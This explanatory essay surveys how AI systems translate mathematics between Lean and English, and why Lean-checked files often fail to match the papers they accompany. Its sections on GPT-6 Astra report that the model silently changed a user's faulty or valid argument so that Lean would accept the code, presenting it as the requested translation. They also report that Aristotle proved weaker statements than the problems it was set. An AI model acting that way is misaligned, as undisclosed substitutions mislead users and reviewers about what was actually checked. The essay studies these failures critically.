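For the Lean sources, the prompt included instructions to plan before writing the theorem and proof, not to invent facts, and to put faithfulness to the formal proof ahead of elegance. It also included a request for textbook-quality prose, which may encourage textbook versions of theorems. The paper does not compare results with and without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

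A second model, CriticLeanGPT, judged each draft. The first model revised rejected drafts, and the researchers set aside any that never passed for manual review. They argue that CriticLeanGPT doesn't miss the same errors as the first model because it is a different model. But two models trained on similar mathematics may both be biased toward the same famous theorem. Repeated attempts also give a wrong draft more chances to pass. CriticLeanGPT was trained to compare English with Lean, while about two-thirds of the sources were in Mizar.

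The paper gives no error rate for the finished English. Another part of the project shows that a trained judge can miss even gross errors. A model called FormalRx checked Lean statements written from English and accepted 10 of the 70 that claimed nothing because their conclusion was simply `True`.

The project's main test provides some indirect evidence that the English was usually adequate. AIProver, working with Claude Code, translated 771 English theorems into Lean, 700 of them originally from Mizar. Two judges compared each Lean statement with the English and, where there was one, with the Mizar original. For 79.8% of the theorems, at least one of four attempts passed every comparison. Even if all 71 theorems without a Mizar original passed, more than three-quarters of the Mizar theorems must also have passed after being translated into English and then into Lean.

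The failures include mistakes made in translating into Lean, so they do not measure errors in the English. The successes depend on two judges, one of which was Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the English. The test also provides little evidence about recall of famous theorems, because the researchers favoured theorems with long proofs and spread their selection across many specialised articles.

Famous theorems are more common among the Lean sources, which come mostly from Mathlib and keep their original names. *AIProver* excludes these theorems from its test because a model asked to formalise one could recall the Lean version instead of working it out. The same familiarity could affect a model that translates the Lean version into English, but the paper does not discuss that risk.

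### Putting a whole proof into words

A proof contains much more detail than the statement it proves, and a readable account has to leave most of it out. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) control what is left out by translating the proof one step at a time.

Lean proofs often consist of commands called *tactics*, each of which changes the known facts or the goal still to be proved. The method extracts the facts and goals before and after each tactic. A program then chooses a hand-written template, such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]", and a language model fills the slots.

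To help with this, the researchers built a *premise library*, a collection of plain-English explanations of the definitions and theorems in Lean and Mathlib. A language model wrote these in advance, starting with the most basic files so that later explanations could build on earlier ones.

Finally, the model combines the steps into a readable proof. Many proofs rely on intermediate results. The model first summarises the proof of each intermediate result, then uses these summaries to write the proof that depends on them. This *recursive summarisation* follows the structure of the Lean proof, so the model never has to summarise all the steps at once.

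Hattrori and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini. One of them checked 1,242 translated steps and recorded the most serious fault in each:

| Steps (%) | Correct | False information | Missing information | Unnecessary information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Templates only | 83.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Library only | 54.0 | 2.5 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
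| Neither | 53.2 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 24.5 |

Fewer than 1% of steps in each row failed because they still contained Lean notation. With the templates, many more steps were correct, mainly because less information was missing or unnecessary. But false information, the category that would include substitutions, became more common. The researchers explain that, without templates, the model wrote less about particular variables and theorems and so had fewer chances to make a false claim.

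### How the 86% score was calculated

To test complete proofs, Hattrori and colleagues took 17 proofs from a Japanese calculus textbook and wrote Lean versions that followed the originals as closely as possible. They then listed the key points in each textbook proof, such as the variables it introduces, the intermediate results it proves and the theorems it uses. There were 108 points in total. A generated proof earned 1 for a point it captured correctly, half for a correct but incomplete mention, and nothing for a point it missed or got wrong:

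$$\text{score} = \frac{87 + 0.5 \times 11}{108} \approx 0.86.$$

Without recursive summarisation, the score was 83%. The two sets of proofs differed more in quality than the small difference in scores suggests. Four of the 17 proofs written without recursion contained reasoning that was not in the original or had substantial logical errors, while the researchers found no significant problems of this kind in the recursive versions. Under this scoring, proofs gain points for including the expected content but lose none for invented content.

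The score also doesn't show whether a model read the Lean proof or recalled a standard one. The Lean proofs followed the same textbook that the key points came from, so a model that ignored the Lean and reproduced a standard proof could also score well. Changing a step in the Lean proof and checking whether the English changed with it would show which the model was doing, but the researchers did not do this.

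They did publish translations of some existing Lean proofs, and the translations contain errors that a count of key points might miss. One theorem states that removing the boundary of a closed ball gives the open ball. A *closed ball* contains every point within distance r of a centre x, including those at exactly distance r, while an *open ball* leaves those out. The Lean proof adds points together and multiplies them by numbers, so it needs a space where these operations make sense. But the English version makes the claim for any *metric space*, which only needs a notion of distance.

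The claim is false for metric spaces in general. Among the integers, for example, the closed ball of radius 1 around 0 contains −1, 0 and 1. Removing its boundary leaves all three, because no other integers are close enough to form a boundary, but the open ball contains only 0. The theorem's lines do not show what kind of space it concerns, so the model may have taken the setting from Mathlib's definition of balls, which is for metric spaces. It also dropped the condition that r is not 0.

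Another translation concerns a 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about two functions, f and g. The Lean version requires that f is not 0 everywhere, but the opening sentence of the English proof leaves this out. Without this condition the claim fails, because g can be anything when f is always 0. The proof uses the condition later, so a careful reader could recover it. The original problem also includes the condition, so recalling the familiar version would not have caused this error.

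In these two examples, the translation left conditions out of the statement of what the proof establishes. The method uses no step template to translate this statement, which readers depend on to know what a Lean file proves.

### Translation by fixed rules

*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a program that informalises Lean using fixed rules instead of a language model. Other software first converts Lean into Dedukti, a simpler formal language. A table then assigns a phrase to each mathematical symbol, and a grammar assembles the phrases into sentences. For one sample statement, Informath produces "Let a and c be integers. Assume that a and c are odd", followed by the conclusion that ab + bc is even for every integer b.

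These rules don't draw on famous theorems. They would not add a closed interval to the false statement about maxima, because no symbol in the source stands for one. They can still mislead if the table contains a mistake or gives a project's unusual concept a familiar name. But a person can check a limited table once, whereas they would have to check a language model's output every time.

Even correct rules can produce ambiguous sentences. Ranta asked readers about "every number is not even". Some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that no number is. Informath avoids such sentences and writes "it is not the case that every number is even", which is clumsier but clear. The statement about maxima can also be misread, because "f(y) is at most f(x) for every y for some x" leaves the order of the quantifiers unclear.

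Readability remains the main weakness. Ranta notes that the output of earlier rule-based systems becomes hard to read as statements and proofs grow more complex. Informath does better by merging repeated phrases and choosing among many wordings, sometimes thousands for a single statement. But converting Lean code to Dedukti often makes it much longer and more complicated, and the resulting English is less fluent than English generated from mathematics written directly in Dedukti.

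Translating proofs is unfinished work. A formal proof is typically 10 to 20 times as long as an ordinary one, so Ranta estimates that a good translation should leave out at least 90% of it. The rules for individual sentences do not determine which parts to leave out.

Language models could help without writing the translation. Ranta suggests that a model could choose the most natural of several wordings the rules have already produced. A poor choice would make the text awkward but not change its meaning. A model could also draft the table of phrases for a person to check. The templates of Hattrori and colleagues restrict the model less, since it still fills the slots and writes the final summary.

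### An unmeasured error rate

None of these studies changed a known Lean statement and checked whether the English changed with it, so they don't show how often current models substitute a familiar theorem when they informalise Lean. Codex's outputs show that such errors are plausible, but Codex is several years old, and we can't estimate a rate from 38 statements without altered versions.

The closest measurements are by Gui and colleagues, who studied translation into Lean. Their results may not carry over to English prose, because it doesn't have to compile and a model may therefore be less likely to repair a false step.

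Ranta concludes that errors are also harder to find in informalisation than in formalisation, because a program can check at least part of a formal translation but not an English one.

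## Mathematical papers that do not match their computer-checked proofs

Many new mathematical papers come with a Lean file. Lean checks only this file, so the check covers the paper only as far as the two texts agree, but readers tend to take the file as proof that the paper is correct. The paper and the file may differ in their main theorems, *lemmas* (the smaller results that lead up to a theorem) or arguments.

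In most known cases, a model translated prose into Lean, which is the reverse of informalisation. In either direction, a reader who doesn't know Lean has to rely on the prose to learn what the computer checked.

### Lean files that lack the main theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of new results by an unreleased model. The collection has 722 papers, many with Lean code. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), OpenAI warns in its notes that the level of verification varies and that results without a Lean version may contain errors.

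In his Xena post, Buzzard lists four questions to ask before relying on such a Lean file. The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the paper's and whether the code compiles. He had no reason to expect failures, but for many of the OpenAI papers nobody had yet worked through all four questions.

By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems fails on the first question. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4 rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture about describing spaces algebraically, has the same problem.

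OpenAI never said that these files contained the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection while some of the Lean versions were incomplete. The 38 cases are therefore not known to be mistranslations. But a reader who sees a paper with Lean code attached may wrongly assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

Buzzard writes that about 45% of the 722 papers have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he counts 290 theorems. Several papers may share a theorem, since OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The collection may also have grown, or people may have counted different things. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number of papers verified in Lean at only 162.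 Buzzard's main finding is nearly the same with either of his totals, because 38 is 13% of 290 and 12% of 325.

*From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports similar gaps in a test of Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a complete proof that compiled for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number of units in exactly one way if both pans of the scale may hold weights. Aristotle proved that there is at least one way, but left out the requirement that there be only one.

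The write-up promotes a competing system, so its exact figures deserve some caution. In all three of its examples, Aristotle left out part or all of the theorem it was supposed to prove, although the write-up describes the failures as proofs of a different theorem. None of the examples involves a better-known theorem.

Checking that a Lean statement is right can take a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, whose statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of the finite simple groups, he thinks the existence of a proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably make the classification false, and then no proof would compile. This reasoning fails when a mistake makes a theorem easier to prove.

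The same problem arises with whole textbooks. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* quotes several objections from a Lean users' forum. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy examined the book and could not find one that was formalised accurately. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry material, the system had proved exactly the theorems already in Mathlib. These comments cover only parts of the collection and don't give an error rate for all 26 books, but they show that Meta's checks, which relied mainly on other AI systems, missed serious errors.

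### Lean proofs with a different argument

Even when a Lean file states the right theorem, its proof may differ from the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen) demonstrates this with two short exercises for GPT-6 Astra. In both, a user supplied a proof in prose and asked for the same argument as Lean code that compiles.

The first is the silent repair described at the start, in which the user's proof squared the wrong factor. A check at x = 0 exposes the mistake:

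| Expression | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 | 1 |
| User's factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)² | −1 |
| Correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1) | 1 |

The proof also includes the false claim that both factors are nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative for x < 1. The user reached a true conclusion only because one error offset the other.

No model could have done everything the user asked, because a faithful translation contains a false step that Lean will reject. GPT-6 Astra could have explained the problem or marked the false step with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But requests for a finished Lean proof usually rule out `sorry`, leaving the model to either fail the request or change the argument.

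In the second exercise, the user's proof is correct. The theorem concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. For any such matrix, the *trace* of A², the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal, is never negative. The proof changes coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal becomes 0. The remaining entries are A's *eigenvalues*, and the trace of A² is the sum of their squares.

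GPT-6 Astra skipped the change of coordinates. It multiplied out A² directly and used the symmetry of A:

$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2) = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}a_{ji} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 \ge 0 .$$

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the Lean proof adds the squares of the entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The user's proof adds the squares of the eigenvalues, which are 3 and −1, and gets 9 + 1 = 10. Both arguments work, but Lean has checked only the first, so the successful check doesn't show that the eigenvalue argument is sound.

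The model may have chosen the direct calculation partly because it is standard and therefore familiar. But the calculation is also shorter and needs less supporting theory, which is enough to explain why a model would use it in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such changes to the way systems search for Lean proofs. A system starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and a proof in prose. It drafts a Lean proof, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. The system never compares the draft's reasoning with the prose during this loop. If the prose proof is wrong, Lean can accept the draft only if it departs from the prose. The need to produce a proof that Lean accepts may also have contributed to the restored numbers and symbols that Gui and colleagues found in translated proofs.

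### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean's check of the proof gives mathematicians confidence in the result. There is a dispute about whether the check also covers the paper's argument.

The argument seems to have come before the formal proof. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, its agents reached their solution on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. But GPT-6 Astra may not have worked from the published version of the paper. If OpenAI revised the text afterwards, some differences could have arisen then.

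Bastounis and colleagues describe two differences in detail. The first concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about smooth functions on a *torus*, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Let F be such a function with an average value of 0. Let N⁻¹F be the function, also with average 0, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma limits the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives. If ‖G‖ with the subscript $C^r$ stands for the largest value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r, the two versions are

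$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

where C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The Lean bound, which follows from the closest Lean theorem after one more routine step, is weaker. It needs information about five extra derivatives of F to reach the same kind of conclusion that the paper reaches with four. At least two other theorems in the Lean code also ask for five.

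The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, where a larger |k| means a shorter wave. In the paper's proof, a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F makes the waves' sizes shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Taking m derivatives of the result removes m of these powers, and N⁻¹ removes one more, leaving $|k|^{-3}$. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite.

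The Lean proof gets its bound from a general-purpose theorem that leaves a factor of $|k|^{-4}$ instead. This is more decay than the sum needs, and it requires the fifth derivative. The paper's calculation can be checked by hand and works if its earlier bound on N⁻¹ is correct, but the Lean file contains no check of the paper's sharper bound.

The second difference is in the proof of Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions of a particular Navier–Stokes problem must be identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities. One step limits the size of an integral that involves w and the difference in pressure, taken over a shell around a ball of radius R. This is the *pressure-flux bound*, and its right-hand side is

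$$\text{Paper:}\quad C\left(\frac{B^{3/2}+B^{1/2}}{R} + \frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad C\left(\frac{(1+\sqrt{B})(AR+1)}{R^2} + \frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

Here B measures how large w is in the region, A measures how sharply w varies, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The final terms are equal, but the other terms differ, and A appears only in the Lean version. An earlier inequality in the paper limits B in terms of A, but deriving the paper's bound from the Lean bound would require one that limits A in terms of B.

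Each version has an advantage. If w is 0, as the lemma eventually proves, the paper's bound is 0, while the Lean bound is still C/R². But the Lean bound holds at every moment in the time interval, and the paper's holds at almost every moment. Both shrink to 0 as R grows, provided that A and B stay bounded, which may be why either can serve as a step in the proof.

The methods differ too. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses the Sobolev inequality, which limits the size of a function in terms of its derivatives, and then needs only a simpler fact about the Riesz transform. The derivatives introduce A. A Lean proof can't just cite a theorem from the literature, because it can use only what has already been proved in Lean. A human expert might have taken the same approach, so this difference is probably due to convenience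 and not to a model recalling a more familiar proof.

### What the Navier–Stokes dispute is about

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. The news site El-Balad quoted Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong" (Reed, 2026). He added that they were not calling it correct either, and that both versions might well solve the problem.

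The disagreement is partly about what OpenAI promised. OpenAI describes its code repository as containing Lean formalisations "of the results presented in" the paper. The two differences do not contradict this description if "results" means the main theorems, but the description is wrong about Lemma 8.6 if "results" includes every numbered lemma and estimate. Reed writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical, but OpenAI does not promise in this description that the arguments are the same.

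OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. We can't tell much from two differences in a long paper about how many others there are. Bastounis and colleagues found the comparison slow and delicate, and they chose these examples because each shows a mismatch. They expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have examined it only preliminarily.

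How much the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wants from the paper. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Someone who plans to use the four-derivative bound in new work has to check the prose. Someone who wants to learn why the equations blow up also has to check it, because the written explanation could be wrong even though the theorem is correct. Reed also quotes Circelli's warning that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review". Circelli and his colleagues want papers with Lean proofs to go through the same review as others.

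Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a broader case for human checking in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but considers this essentially an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to understand a result by questioning it until they are convinced, and that a certificate is no substitute for this process.

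### A limit on perfect translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, as they define the task, no computer program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. The program must always answer, either with a faithful Lean translation or by stating that the text has none.

Their proof uses a text that looks trivial. Its author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The text makes sense only if such an n exists.

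For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Lean may still accept a translation, because its function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes n equal 0 and r equal 1, and the identity becomes 4 = 4. Lean has then checked a correct statement about a number that the original text did not define.

With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can always decide whether n exists, because polynomials of this kind can encode the behaviour of any computer program. Bastounis and colleagues build them so that n exists exactly when a given program runs forever on at least one input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem* in general, which asks whether a program will stop on one given input. Deciding whether n exists is even harder, since a method for solving the halting problem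 would still not settle every case. More elaborate versions of the text lead to still harder questions, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

This worst-case result means that any translator will fail on some texts, but it does not show how often such texts occur in real papers. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general, yet anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. The Navier–Stokes differences involve nothing undecidable either, since a reader can see that m + 4 and m + 5 are different.

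The result depends on the requirement that a translator refuse texts with undefined terms. If a faithful translation is allowed to be false, a translator can instead write "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for it", which is a well-formed Lean statement whether or not n exists. The hard question of whether n exists would then arise only when somebody tried to prove the statement. Bastounis and colleagues have stronger grounds for their practical conclusion that Lean's acceptance of a translation does not show it to be faithful.

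### Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how a formal version can differ from its sources without any known error. Its main statement is short and requires a, b and c to be positive, so it avoids the mistake in Buzzard's two lines. The intermediate results are harder to compare with their sources because they correspond to decades of research papers. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

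*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares selected parts of the Lean code with the literature. For each part, one AI agent listed the differences between the code and the corresponding paper. A second agent then checked this list against both texts and looked for anything the first had missed.

The overall argument is the classical one. A solution of Fermat's equation would give rise to a Frey curve, which is a special kind of *elliptic curve* (a curve defined by a cubic equation). Wiles's work shows that this curve is *modular*, meaning it is tied to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. A further theorem produces a modular form of a very restricted kind. No such form exists, so there can be no solution.

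The Lean code and the literature define "modular" differently. A standard survey by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor uses several equivalent geometric conditions, one of which is that there is a certain kind of map from a modular curve to the elliptic curve. The Lean definition is numerical and requires that, for each prime p apart from some exceptions, the pth coefficient of the modular form equals a number obtained by counting the elliptic curve's points modulo p. Mathematicians know that the two definitions agree, but Asher did not find a proof of this in the Lean code. The numerical definition is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem.

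Other results in the code are narrower than their counterparts in the papers. One definition in the survey identifies a *Galois representation*, which records the symmetries of solutions to equations, with another that comes from a modular form. The corresponding Lean definition applies only to Frey curves and requires two lists of numbers to have matching remainders. Getting from the Lean definition to the survey's takes a further argument, which Asher did not find in the code either.

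None of the differences Asher investigated established an error in the literature or in the Lean proof. The audit covered only selected passages and relied on AI agents, and a search through 13 million lines can easily miss a connecting theorem. The code proves Fermat's Last Theorem, but the audit's findings suggest that a mathematician who wants to cite the code for one of the more general theorems in the papers should first check whether the Lean version is general enough.

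### Papers written after the Lean proof

Some teams produce the Lean proof first and write the paper afterwards. At the start-up Axiom, researchers give the system AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. It translates the problem into Lean and finds a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Mathematicians then write an explanation of the proof. Mistakes can enter both when the system translates the problem and when people explain the proof.

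Mathematicians who let a model explain a proof may still have to do much of the explaining themselves. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up. Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable. It is unclear whether the models wrote it from the Lean code or from earlier drafts. The two mathematicians began going through the steps one by one and rewriting them for other researchers.

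## Checking a restatement by translating it back

*Back-translation* helps a reader who doesn't know Lean check a Lean file against the paper it came from. A second translator puts the Lean statement back into English, and a person or a model compares the result with the original English passage.

The method works only if the second translation is faithful. A back-translator that writes down a familiar theorem instead of the statement it was given can hide a fault in the Lean code or make correct code look faulty.

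### A blind translator and a judge

Amster and colleagues designed the tool claimcheck to reduce this risk. It makes two calls to language models. In the first, an *informaliser*, which is not shown the original requirement, describes in English what the formal text guarantees. In the second, a judge, which is not shown the formal text, compares this description with the requirement and decides whether the two express the same guarantee.

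One example uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The requirement is to remove the front element of an array `a` (an ordered list of values) and return the result as `c`. The formal specification says

`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

Dafny counts positions from 0, and a range like this one includes its starting position but not its final one, so the specification keeps everything except the last element. Given the array 7, 8, 9, the result should be 8, 9, but the specification makes it 7, 8. The correct range is `a[1..]`. Dafny's verifier doesn't report an error because a program can satisfy the faulty specification.

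The informaliser wrote that `c` contains "all elements except the last one". The judge compared this with a requirement about the front element and rejected the specification.

The informaliser was only partly blind, because the specification includes the function's name, `remove_front`. Here it followed the range rather than the name. The experiments with misleading names in programs suggest that other models, or the same model on harder code, might follow the name instead.

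### Scores on edited statements

To test claimcheck, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal text. The 362 Dafny pairs come from textbook programs. The rest are problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, written in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, three languages for formal proofs. The two texts agree in 1,854 pairs and disagree in the other 1,380. Most of the mismatched pairs come from damaging a correct formal text, for example by negating it, changing a number or turning "less than" into "at most".

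Damaging correct texts lets a judge reject anything that looks edited without working out what it means. To prevent this, the formal texts in 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs were edited in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding "and true" to a statement or putting "not not" in front of it. Computer proofs confirmed each edit in Dafny and Lean, and a general logical argument covers each type of edit in Isabelle and Rocq.

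The researchers report *macro recall*, which gives faithful and faulty pairs equal weight:

$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful pairs accepted}}{\text{all faithful pairs}} + \frac{\text{faulty pairs rejected}}{\text{all faulty pairs}}\right).$$

A judge that accepts every pair scores 50%. A judge that rejects every edited pair scores about 72%, but it would have scored 100% if the test had not included harmless rewrites.

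The two baselines each showed a single judge the requirement and the formal text together. The plain judge got nothing else, while the informed judge also got a list of harmless rewrites and of mismatches to look for. Claimcheck's judge has the same list, so the informed judge is the fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the judging, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the informaliser.

| Macro recall (%) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
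|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed single judge | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Claimcheck, with the formal text also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck beat the plain judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the informed judge by 4.2 to 6.0. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms on faithful pairs. Depending on the language, the informed judge accepted 66.5% to 85.6% of these pairs and claimcheck accepted 77.8% to 91.7%. Detection of faulty pairs rose by about 2 points in Dafny and fell in the other three languages.

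### How expectation changes a description

In another experiment, Amster and colleagues let the informaliser read the requirement before describing the formal text. They changed nothing else, and the share of faulty pairs the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The share of faithful pairs it accepted stayed the same or rose.

This is direct evidence that expectation affects a rendering. The formal texts were the same, so the informaliser must have described some faulty ones differently once it had the requirement they were meant to express. The new descriptions were closer to the requirement but less accurate about the formal text.

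However, some of the new descriptions may only have left out the faulty detail, so the drop is not a substitution rate. The expectation also came from the prompt, whereas in most of the cases so far it came from the model's training. Withholding the requirement removes the prompt's influence but not the influence of training. An informaliser that recognises a Putnam problem from its formal version may still remember the original problem.

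### Faults that claimcheck missed in Lean

On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the 665 faulty pairs, while the informed single judge caught 95.9%. Claimcheck therefore missed roughly 77 pairs and the judge roughly 27. The informaliser may have hidden some faults by describing the original problem instead of the damaged one. Amster and colleagues report the drop but do not explain it.

The paper's published scores imply that the judge caught about 92–94% of the faulty pairs when it was given the Lean statement as well as the description. The description may have lost some faults that were still visible in the Lean. But the judge also rejected about 10 to 12 percentage points more of the faithful pairs than with the description alone, so it may just have become more likely to reject any pair.

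The kind of fault may also matter. Just over half of the faulty Lean pairs have a changed number or a slightly loosened or tightened inequality, which is easy to lose in a paraphrase. The Isabelle and Rocq sets contain no such pairs and consist mostly of negated statements, which are hard to overlook. Nobody proved that the edits to the Lean statements changed their meaning, so a few may be equivalent to the originals, and accepting those would be correct.

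Another possible cause is that the informaliser applied one of its instructions too broadly. The researchers told it to ignore structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. Reading the descriptions of the roughly 77 missed pairs would settle much of this, because each one either restores the original problem, leaves out the damaged detail, or reports the damage correctly but the judge overlooks it.

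### Stronger judges and an earlier negative result

The benefit of back-translation depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, using the version that also shows the judge the formal text. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its plain baseline. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4% to 94.8% when it just read both texts. With back-translation, its score stayed within a point of its informed baseline in every language, such as 95.2% with back-translation and 95.6% without on Lean.

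So for a judge as good as Gemini, the extra step seems to add computation with little benefit. However, the researchers did not test Gemini on the version that hides the formal text, which worked better for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Mathesis* (2025) had already found that translating a restatement back can work less well than judging it directly. It tested methods against human labels of whether Lean versions of problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, were correct. Translating the Lean back and measuring its similarity to the original scored an F1 of 0.65. A model that judged the two texts directly scored 0.85, and LeanScorer, the project's own method, scored 0.92.

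Judge strength can't explain why the results differ. *Mathesis* used DeepSeek-V3 throughout, and in the claimcheck experiments weaker judges gained the most. The comparison step may partly explain the difference, since two problems that differ in one number are very similar overall. The faults also had different origins, as models made the ones in *Mathesis* while translating, whereas most of those in claimcheck came from deliberate edits.

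### How many alarms are real

Faulty pairs make up 43% of the claimcheck test. In a carefully prepared collection they might be much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 Lean statements are faulty and that the error rates from the test carry over. Claimcheck caught 88.4% of faulty Lean pairs and accepted 87.4% of faithful ones, so

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.884}{0.05 \times 0.884 + 0.95 \times 0.126} \approx 0.27 .$$

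Only about 27% of the alarms would be real. The informed single judge caught more faults but accepted only 70.5% of the faithful pairs, so its alarms would be less reliable still:

| Out of 1,000 statements, 50 of them faulty | Claimcheck | Informed single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty statements flagged | 44 | 48 |
| Faithful statements flagged | 120 | 280 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 15% |
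| Faulty statements missed | 6 | 2 |

The better choice depends on who handles the alarms. An expert with time to read 328 statements would find four more faults with the single judge than with claimcheck, which would require reading half as many statements.

These numbers are only a guide. More than half of the faithful Lean pairs in the test are artificial rewrites, which real files rarely contain, and false alarms might be less common without them. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how many statements are faulty. If a quarter of the statements were faulty, about 70% of claimcheck's alarms would be real.

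*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that combines several checks on Lean versions of formulas from the DLMF, a reference work on mathematical functions. Each version has to satisfy both a judge that sees the two texts together and a judge that sees only a back-translation. Requiring both lets fewer faults through but rejects more faithful statements. The system also runs a numerical check and a check for *vacuity*, where a statement is true only because nothing can meet its conditions. The numerical check can expose a false formula but not a silent repair, because a repaired formula gives the right numbers.

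### Which text implies the other

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't tell a reader whether the formal statement claims too much or too little. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had their judges answer two questions instead. Let A be the Lean statement or its back-translation, and B the textbook's statement. The judge decides whether A implies B and whether B implies A, and the answers determine the verdict:

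| A implies B | B implies A | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | The two differ only in wording. |
| Yes | No | Stronger | The textbook says that suitable constants exist, and the Lean version gives formulas for them. |
| No | Yes or no | Different | The textbook covers matrices of every size, and the Lean version only sizes 1 to 7. |

The judge must also find the two statements similar in meaning, so that unrelated true theorems don't pass as equivalent. As an exception, several Lean theorems can together match one textbook theorem if each covers a different case.

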